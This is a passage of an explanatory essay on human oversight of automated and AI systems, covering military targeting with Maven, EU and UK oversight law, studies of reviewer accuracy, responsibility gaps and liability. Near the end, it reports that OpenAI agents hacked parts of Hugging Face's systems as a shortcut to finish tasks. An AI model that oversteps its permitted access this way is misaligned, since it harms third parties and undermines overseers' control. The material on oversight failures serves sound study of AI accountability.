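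Former military officials quoted by Military Times in March blamed humans, not AI, because people had maintained the outdated data. If the later accounts are accurate, this explains how the error began but not fully why it went uncaught. Some staff thought the software was checking the age of the intelligence, but its maker says it was never meant to do that. This goes beyond automation complacency, because these staff were relying on a safeguard that may not have existed.

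Centcom's team for reducing civilian harm, which might have asked about the school, had also shrunk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the Pentagon's teams of this kind, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site, and the officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

### What a reviewer can check

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that a human in the loop is not always a meaningful safeguard. When a system draws a conclusion from thousands of data points, she says, no person could sift through them all to check whether it is wrong. More reviewers would help only if they could divide the data and still understand it as a whole.

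Khlaaf's argument applies fully when the only evidence for a target is a pattern the system has found, such as phone contacts and travel that suggest someone is a fighter. It applies less to a building. A recent photograph or the school's website would have been enough for a reviewer to question the site in Minab without retracing how Maven came to recommend it. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the database Maven used, because someone who spent two hours comparing Maven's entry with that database would have found that they agreed.

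Time still limits this kind of checking. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) describes the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of an American nuclear attack was a false alarm. Petrov had 30 minutes to decide, while the Patriot operators in Kuwait had one minute and no second source to consult.

The case for machines is that people make these mistakes without AI and may make more of them. In 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after US forces misidentified their target. Maven's founding director said that before the program, staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. A program can also check the thousandth target in the same way as the first, which tired people may not do. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that several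 targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

This seems the strongest argument for more automation in targeting, because here speed helps find reasons against a strike, but it does not support removing the person. Military Times cites Defense Department data that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%. At that rate, an analyst who confirmed labels without looking would approve about four wrong ones in every ten. The models may have improved since, but the number of targets they help produce is not evidence that they are reliable.

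### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not require a person to approve each target. "Appropriate" could mean that a person does so, or that a commander decides where and when to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets.

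The rule also concerns weapons, whereas Maven recommends targets to people. A Tomahawk that flies to coordinates approved by a commander would seem to satisfy it even if the coordinates belong to a school. Such a strike would also seem to satisfy the ban on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which Anthropic tried to keep in its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld that label in September 2026. Neither side's terms would have required anyone to check whether the intelligence on Minab was out of date.

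President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and required a review every year after that. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition resembles Baum and Laux's switch more than their gate.

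The Pentagon's targeting doctrine moved in the same direction in April. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the revised text says that humans initiate actions today, and envisages future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The text says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, but warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This can be consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice rather than possible future systems.

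Congress may define the standard more closely. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft defence bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June would require ways to supervise a system, intervene and return to manual control. It would also require records of the data and logic behind each target, and set up a database of failures and near misses. The records could matter most in a case like Minab, where outsiders still depend on anonymous accounts to learn what the reviewers saw.

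Rules of this kind need staff to carry them out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of these projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

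### The talks at the United Nations

Campaigners want a stronger standard than appropriate judgment, usually "meaningful human control" over each use of force. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he calls "morally repugnant".

Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. They gave their expert group until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible new instrument. In November 2025, 156 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution urging the group to finish that work with a view to negotiations. Five voted against, including the United States and Russia. Assembly resolutions need only a majority but are not binding. The Geneva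 talks could produce a binding treaty, but they work by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block one alone.

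## Laws that require a person to oversee the machine

While diplomats in Geneva argue about human control of weapons, the European Union (EU) and Britain have already written human oversight into civilian law. What they require of the person varies a good deal:

| Law | What it covers | What it asks for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | AI in uses the Act lists as high-risk, or in the safety systems of certain products | A trained person who can understand, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
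| EU Machinery Regulation | Most new machines, but not cars, ships or weapons | A machine that is safe without a constant operator, with a remote supervisor where relevant | 20 January 2027 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Serious decisions about individuals made solely by automated means | A human decision, unless an exception applies | 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same kind of decision | Safeguards, including human review on request | 2026 |

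### Article 14, one ability at a time

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. The Act excludes military systems, and its high-risk list does not include ordinary coding agents. The current text of the oversight rule, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires firms that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. It also lists five things the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

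Overseers must understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. Knowing one specific limitation may help an overseer more than a general course on AI. A safety driver who knew that Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks would have known to watch for them.

Overseers must also "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five requirements, because the 2010 review of complacency and bias found that neither training nor instructions prevented the problem. A provider might try to comply with an on-screen warning. The law could have required designs that reduce the bias, such as having overseers record their own view before seeing the system's.

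The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. If a hiring tool gives an applicant a score of 80, the recruiter needs to know whether the applicant has an 80% chance of doing the job well or scored higher than 80% of the other applicants.

Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, or decide not to use the system. Australia's aged-care tool would not meet this requirement, because assessors who disagree with its result cannot change it.

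Finally, the people overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Ensuring that the state is safe is much harder than providing the button. For example, a driverless car that stops at a dark junction may be safe for its passengers but still block an ambulance.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each checker missed 20% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because two people looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to make the same mistake. National or EU lawmakers can drop the second check where they consider it disproportionate in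 policing, migration and border control, which are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

An overseer could have all five abilities and still miss most errors, so much depends on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively". The overseer is also supposed to deal with problems that other safeguards miss. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these safeguards, which include risk management, good data, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. If they work well, the remaining errors will be rare and probably hard to spot.

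The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, its own duties. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

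These duties match two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions fairly well, because authority gives an overseer causal power, and competence and training help with epistemic access. Self-control, which boredom or tiredness can destroy, has no equivalent unless "support" includes rest and a reasonable workload. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum time per case or number of staff. A hospital and a bank need different numbers, but without any minimum an employer could train one overseer very well and then assign that person 2,000 decisions a day.

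### Later dates, and systems the Act may miss

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on a later decision that the standards were available, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

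A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and this exemption covers further copies of the same model. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that lacks the features Article 14 requires, provided the first copy went on sale before December 2027 and the design has not changed significantly since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

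The Act may also not cover some harmful systems because they are too simple. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and Robodebt's division of annual income by 26 very probably fits that description. More elaborate rule-based systems are harder to classify because the 2026 amendments include "expert and knowledge-based systems" in a list of AI types. A welfare agency could do as much damage with a spreadsheet as with a neural network, but people harmed by the spreadsheet would have to rely on other laws.

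### Machinery law stops assuming a driver

European machinery law shows more clearly how legislators came to accept unattended machines. In the 2006 directive, which is still in force, legislators assumed that a moving machine has a driver, who may ride on it, walk beside it or steer it by remote control. The European Commission noted in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) that the directive did not provide for driverless machines and set no requirements for autonomous ones.

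The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. The old rules apply to machines that reach the EU market before then, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The regulation covers many machines, including factory robots, driverless warehouse trucks and robots that weed fields.

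The EU's new machinery regulation introduces the category of "autonomous mobile machinery", which can travel and work safely without constant interaction with an operator. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, from CEMA, the European farm-machinery industry's association, the machine must stay within a defined working area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection. A remote supervisor may receive information and alerts from the machine, and can stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position.

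The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, but the regulation's annex forbids a machine with this supervisory function to operate while the function is inactive. Regulators have applied similar caution to remotely monitored boilers. The supervisor is a switch in Baum and Laux's sense, and has deliberately few commands so that nobody can drive the machine remotely and call it supervision.

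Under the regulation, designers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", in the text reprinted by Certifico, as they had to under the 2006 directive. Machinery law therefore treats prolonged watching as a hazard for the designer to remove, much as Bainbridge would have wanted. The AI Act gives overseers the task of monitoring but leaves their working conditions largely to the employer. Faas and colleagues argue that badly designed work is itself one of the ways oversight fails, a connection the AI Act misses.

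Some machines keep learning after they are sold, which the regulation calls "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must account for how such a machine will behave once it is in use. Under the annex, the machine must not go beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. An outside body must also assess safety components that use machine learning in this way, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

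These rules partly solve the problem of testing a machine whose actions nobody specified in advance. An inspector who approves a weeding robot in March cannot know every route it will learn by September, but can test whether it stops at the edge of the field. That test helps with the dangers of a robot leaving its permitted area. It would help much less if the robot learned to mistake a crop for a weed, because it could destroy the harvest without leaving the field.

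EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the 2026 amendments took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules so that, in principle, manufacturers will not need separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must instead add matching requirements, including human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The new machinery rules could therefore apply without these requirements for 18 months from January 2027.

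### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree, as the refusal of a loan would. The right applies whether the software learned its rules or a programmer wrote them, so it can cover systems as simple as Robodebt.

An organisation may automate the decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

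Under guidance that European data protection authorities issued in 2018, a firm can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee click "confirm" at the end. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a less obvious way to avoid the rule, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company.

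A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. If the court had accepted this argument, she could not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the bank could not have explained a score it did not calculate.

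The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan. The Court of Justice also confirmed that Article 22 is a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. It left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

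This shifts the legal question from whether a person was present to how much that person contributed. In Baum and Laux's terms, the loan officer was a gate because every refusal had to go through the bank, but an officer who merely followed the score provided no oversight.

The test is still hard to apply because, as with Claude Code's approval prompts, a high rate of agreement does not prove that the loan officer is inattentive. To find out, a regulator would have to check how often the officer noticed when a file contained a good reason to depart from the score, such as a debt that belonged to someone else with the same name.

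### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR's rule after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically without fitting one of the three exceptions. They must tell the people affected about the decision, let them give their views and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that rely on especially sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity.

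The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not say how much time or information makes involvement meaningful, though ministers can make regulations on this. An assessor who types in answers but cannot change the result would very probably have no meaningful involvement. It is less clear whether an official who can change the result but has 40 seconds to read a 12-page file is meaningfully involved.

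The argument for the British approach is reasonable. Checking every decision is expensive, most decisions are probably uncontroversial, and a firm that must involve a person in all of them may settle for token involvement. It makes sense to use reviewers' time on the people who object.

The safeguard works only if people object, and many recipients of Robodebt letters never replied. The EU's rule relies less on individuals to object, but its exceptions allow many of the same decisions.

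### Green's objection

All these laws rest on the assumption that a person in the right position can oversee the machine. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, challenged that assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies from around the world and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials be free to override the machine, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

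Green first argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They defer to bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people used an algorithm's risk scores to predict how criminal defendants would behave. They did worse than the algorithm alone, could not judge how accurate it was, and responded to its scores in racially biased ways. Explaining an algorithm's output does not reliably solve the problem and can make people trust the algorithm too much.

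His second argument, which follows from the first, is that officials who believe a person will catch the errors may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable. The oversight rule then makes a flawed system look legitimate and allows the agency and the vendor to blame the person at the end of the process. Gaube and colleagues support human oversight but accept that it carries both risks.

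Newer evidence on coding agents strengthens Green's first argument, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Robodebt is evidence against it, because the harm began once the government removed the officers who had checked each debt. Those officers gathered facts the computer did not have, whereas Green's evidence mostly concerns people who look at a machine's answer and guess whether it is right. His criticism is convincing for that second kind of work, which a law that only requires "a human" will often produce because it is the cheapest.

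Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that any human oversight they rely on works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

This would rightly put the burden of proof on the agency, which, unlike a benefit recipient, can run a trial. Australia's health department would have had to test the aged-care tool with and without an override before launching it, instead of arguing about the override a year later. The requirement would cause delay, which is also harmful if the existing human decisions are slow or biased. A sensible version would compare the new arrangement with the one it replaces rather than demand perfection.

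### Measuring whether oversight works

An agency that accepted Green's demand would need to know what to measure. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework that came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. They describe three increasingly demanding ways for an overseer to reduce harm. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects the system's mistakes and leaves its good decisions in place, so the two do better together than either would alone.

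Handover and error detection would need different tests. A company could test handover by cutting the system off without warning and timing the operator's response. To test error detection, it would have to plant errors and count both the errors the operator catches and the false alarms.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones but also overrides 4% of the right ones, turning them into mistakes. The reviewer corrects 30 decisions and spoils 38, so 58 are wrong at the end, compared with 50 if nobody had intervened. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

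catch rate × share of decisions that are wrong > false-override rate × share that are right

With a 60% catch rate, this reviewer would reduce the total number of mistakes only by overriding fewer than about 3.2% of the correct decisions. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If wrongly refusing a benefit did ten times as much damage as wrongly granting one, an agency would have to give wrongful refusals ten times the weight, and might accept a reviewer who increased the total number of mistakes.

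When oversight fails such a test, the framework helps to find out why. Its questions are whether the overseers had the right information, noticed it and interpreted it correctly, and then whether they could act and had a suitable action available. The analyst who logged changes at the Minab site in a separate system had noticed the problem, but the information was not available to the people choosing the targets.

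The framework also distinguishes between people who correct single outputs in real time, people who look for patterns and redesign the system, and people who enforce the rules. For example, a radiologist might correct the software's reading of one scan, while a safety officer might notice that the software has been getting worse for a month. Article 14 focuses on the first role, although the second may prevent more harm.

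The framework is still mostly a plan for doing the measurement. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on four applications, including hiring and automated insulin delivery. In the hiring case, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the oversight to the other. Finding this on paper is useful, but they have not shown that organisations using the template have fewer accidents. They also acknowledge that regulatory criteria are hard to turn into tests, and that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several AI agents interact.

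### Dignity, appeal and correction

Defenders of required human oversight can reply that catching errors is only part of its purpose. The idea predates modern AI. A 1978 French law barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality, however accurate the profile was. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people who judge others should themselves be liable to be judged, a position that a judge, unlike a program, can imagine being in.

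This is a serious reason to keep people in criminal courts even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. It is less persuasive for parking permits, where most applicants would probably prefer a quick, correct answer. It also does not justify token approval, because an official who never reads the file shows the applicant no respect.

The argument from appeal is stronger, and the same arithmetic supports it. People who appeal are much more likely than others to have received a wrong decision. Here is the reviewer from the earlier example, with the same abilities, doing each job:

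| | Routine check of 1,000 decisions | 1,000 appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 30 | 300 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 38 | 20 |
| Wrong after review | 58 | 220 |

The reviewer adds errors in the routine check but removes more than half the errors on appeal. The assumption that half of appeals are justified is plausible, since 59% of the Australian aged-care reviews that reached a ruling on the decision succeeded. A real reviewer might do better, because the person appealing can supply a payslip or a doctor's letter that the system never had.

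People can also correct the system itself. A successful appeal fixes only one decision, but a tribunal that sees the same mistake 50 times has found a faulty rule. Australian tribunal members found Robodebt's fault this way, but the department kept using the rule. A right to human review protects far more people if the law also requires the organisation to look for patterns in the cases it loses.

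Green's objection therefore doesn't defeat the right to be heard by a person, because the value of that right doesn't depend entirely on the reviewer's accuracy. The objection does apply when an organisation claims that a human check makes a risky system safe enough to use, and the organisation should have to prove that claim. The Commission could still move the AI Act towards requiring this proof without another amendment. It has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and it could state in them that "effectively" means the provider has tested its overseers with planted errors and recorded both the errors they missed and the correct outputs they overruled.

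## Who is responsible when no person made the decision

Even a well-tested overseer will miss some errors, and when an error hurts somebody, people call for accountability. Accountability involves at least four tasks: explaining how the harm happened, taking the blame, paying for the damage, and fixing the system. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB explained what went wrong, a court punished the safety driver, and Uber settled with members of the victim's family and changed its software.

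A machine whose behaviour nobody can predict is a bigger problem for blame than for payment or repair, because blaming someone fairly depends on what that person knew and could have done at the time. A company can pay for damage that it took every care to avoid, and an investigator can explain a crash without having caused it.

### A harm with nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could fairly be blamed. He began with ordinary products. Someone who burns down their own house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. With a complicated machine, the operator learns what it will do from the manual instead of from common knowledge. The manual therefore transfers control,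 and with it responsibility, from the maker to the operator.

From there the argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so its maker cannot predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
3. The operator cannot do so either, because no manual describes behaviour that the machine has yet to learn.
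4. Often nobody can supervise the machine as it runs, because it has more information than a person, acts too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Some of the harm it causes will therefore have nobody who is fairly responsible.

Matthias also thought that society would not give up such machines, so the gap would widen. In one of his examples, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that the lift's average performance will approach the best possible, but not that it will collect this passenger. In another, a robot dog learns to gallop to save its battery, then runs into a small child.

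The argument does not apply to fixed-rule systems such as Robodebt, because people can read and correct their rules. It also applies less directly to many current AI systems, which learn during training and then run as a fixed version until the company updates them. The company can test that version before releasing it, but not in every situation that will arise.

### Where the argument can fail

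Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides replies to the responsibility gap into those that deny it, those that accept it without much concern, and those that treat it as a serious problem. The most persuasive objection to the gap is that the people who chose to deploy the system remain answerable for that choice, because responsibility does not require foreseeing the particular act. For example, someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, because they knew of the danger even if they could not predict which child it would bite.

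Matthias argued that statistical knowledge does not settle who is responsible for an error. Even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, he wrote, this does not guarantee against errors. But a company can make a responsible decision without a guarantee. If it expects an agent to delete the wrong file once in 100,000 tasks, it can decide whether to give the agent access to a live database. Matthias allowed in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He called this "a different point", but it seems to be the main one in most real accidents.

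Sebastian Köhler and two fellow philosophers have argued that everyday ideas of responsibility are robust enough for autonomous technology. On this approach, a harm with nobody to blame need not be a responsibility gap. A deployer who took an unreasonable risk is to blame, but if they took proper care, the harm was an accident. Matthias accepted that ordinary accidents can have no culprit. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. How many such accidents society should tolerate is still disputed, since thousands of wrongly refused benefits are harder to accept than one lost vehicle.

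Others reject the step about supervision. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* points out that lifts once had human operators, and that nobody claimed there was a responsibility gap when those operators disappeared. Other parties became answerable, as they did when boiler owners stopped using attendants. Some philosophers go further and argue that AI accidents have too many responsible people rather than none, because engineers, managers and customers each controlled part of what happened. That would contradict Matthias's claim that nobody has enough control, but each of these people could easily blame the others.

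Daniel Tigard makes a less conventional objection in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He treats responsibility as a flexible process that can include the technology itself as well as its makers and operators. People can correct a machine or take it out of service, but this is closer to repair than to blame, and it would give very little to the family of someone killed by a machine.

A recent incident at OpenAI comes close to Matthias's description. In 2026 the company acknowledged that its agents had compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed this to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and describes the hacking as a shortcut the agent found. But OpenAI built the agents, set the tasks and controlled the conditions in which they ran.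 Whether it deserves blame depends on whether its precautions were reasonable given what it knew, which is a familiar question about carelessness. After this incident, no developer can plausibly claim that a similar attack was unforeseeable.

Serious harm can occur without anyone being to blame, but only when everyone took reasonable care. Such cases are much less common than harms that no person specifically chose.

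### The moral crumple zone

Matthias feared that there would be no one to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, is more worried that the nearest person will be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Yet managers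 had chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a pipe whose blockage helped start the accident.

Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case, the manufacturer was blamed. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then inquiries had already faulted the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones to form mostly right after a well-publicised accident, when reporters can describe what the operator did but know little about the design.

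Formal rules can have the same effect. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give them final authority over it, even if software controls it for most of the flight. Elish also uses Air France 447 as an example, because American news reports in 2012 concentrated on the pilots. A French court put the responsibility on Air France and Airbus instead, but not until 2026.

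The two theories are compatible. Elish tries to explain only who absorbs the blame when gaps in accountability arise, not why they arise. She also writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability, although she thinks perceptions influence official reports and may discourage people from using their legal rights.

The Tempe crash fits Elish's account better than Matthias's, because identifiable people at Uber had decided how the car would brake and who would watch it, but only the safety driver faced charges. It doesn't fit perfectly, because the driver had more control than most of the operators Elish describes.

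Robodebt doesn't fit either account neatly. Government lawyers had warned officials about income averaging before the scheme began, so some people had both foresight and control. No front-line operator took the blame, because the scheme had removed the officers who used to check each debt.

### Control without constant watching

One way to prevent both problems is to ensure, before a system runs, that a suitable person will be responsible for it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for this. It develops them for the debate on autonomous weapons but also applies them to driverless cars.

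A condition called tracking requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If those facts were different, the system should behave differently. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. If the officials' accounts are right, the targeting process that led to the Minab strike failed a similar test, because the recommendation stayed the same after part of a naval compound had become a school.

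The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that responsibility lies with the commanders, who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is malicious, and together they have all the knowledge they need, but a responsibility gap remains because no single person meets both requirements. The reported confusion over Maven was similar, since some staff expected the software to flag old intelligence and its maker says it was never meant to do that.

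Both conditions concern what people built into the system and what they understood when they put it to use, so neither requires anyone to watch it in real time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this with a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible because they chose to drink earlier. Similarly, an engineer or manager who made the decisive choice months earlier can be responsible for what an automated system does.

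A boiler that an operator visits every three days can meet both conditions. It shuts down when the water is low, as its owner would want, and the owner understands the arrangement and is legally responsible for it. But someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present without being in meaningful control. People can also strengthen control by changing the machine's surroundings, such as by giving driverless cars separate lanes if the cars cannot deal safely with cyclists.

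A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control of it and is therefore culpable. Robodebt would seem to meet the conditions too if the relevant reasons were those of the officials who wanted savings without staff, but it fails if they include Parliament's purpose of supporting people in the fortnights when they had no work. Deciding which reasons are relevant takes a separate moral argument, so the theory is more useful for finding who was in control than for judging how they used that control.

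### Four ways to pay

The law can make somebody pay even if nobody deserves blame. The main arrangements differ in what an injured person has to show:

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the injured person must show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Reasonable care would have prevented the harm |
| Strict liability | Whoever the law names, such as a manufacturer | The product or activity caused the harm; for products, usually also a defect |
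| Employer's liability | The employer, even a careful one | An employee did wrong in the course of the job |
| Insurance | The insurer, out of premiums | The policy covers the harm |

Suppose a company's delivery robots injure one person a year, at a cost of £200,000 to the victim. A better sensor would cost £150,000 a year and prevent half the injuries, saving £100,000 a year on average. Under negligence, a court that weighs the cost of a precaution against its benefit would not call the company careless for doing without the sensor, so the victim would get nothing. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay the victim £200,000. It still would not buy the sensor, because paying for the injuries would cost less, but it would do better to withdraw the robots if they earned less than £200,000 a year.

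Strict liability therefore covers the harm that remains after everyone has taken reasonable care, which is where Matthias's gap in blame is most plausible. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model bill that would apply strict liability to developers of the most advanced AI, and argues that this would give them a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. In the robot example, though, both rules give the same incentive to take precautions. The group's argument is stronger where a court cannot easily tell what reasonable care would have been, as may often happen with new AI systems. It is weaker for the catastrophes that most concern the group, because a company can pay only as much as its assets and insurance cover.

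Employer's liability seems a natural model for AI agents that do employees' work, but it normally requires wrongdoing by the employee, and it is unclear what would count as wrongdoing by software. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay answer that courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. They suggest that judges consider five factors, including how far the agent departed from its instructions and how persistently it pursued its goal. An agent's conduct could then count against a person or company without the agent becoming a legal person. No court has to follow this test, but claimants could use it to argue their case.

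California has dealt with the matter more simply. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* mentions Air Canada's failed argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, made after the chatbot misinformed a passenger about fares. The California law does not create strict liability, and a defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Defendants may therefore still rely on Matthias's second premise as an ordinary defence.

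### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies a form of strict liability to software. According to *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024), this includes AI systems and software that customers use online. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

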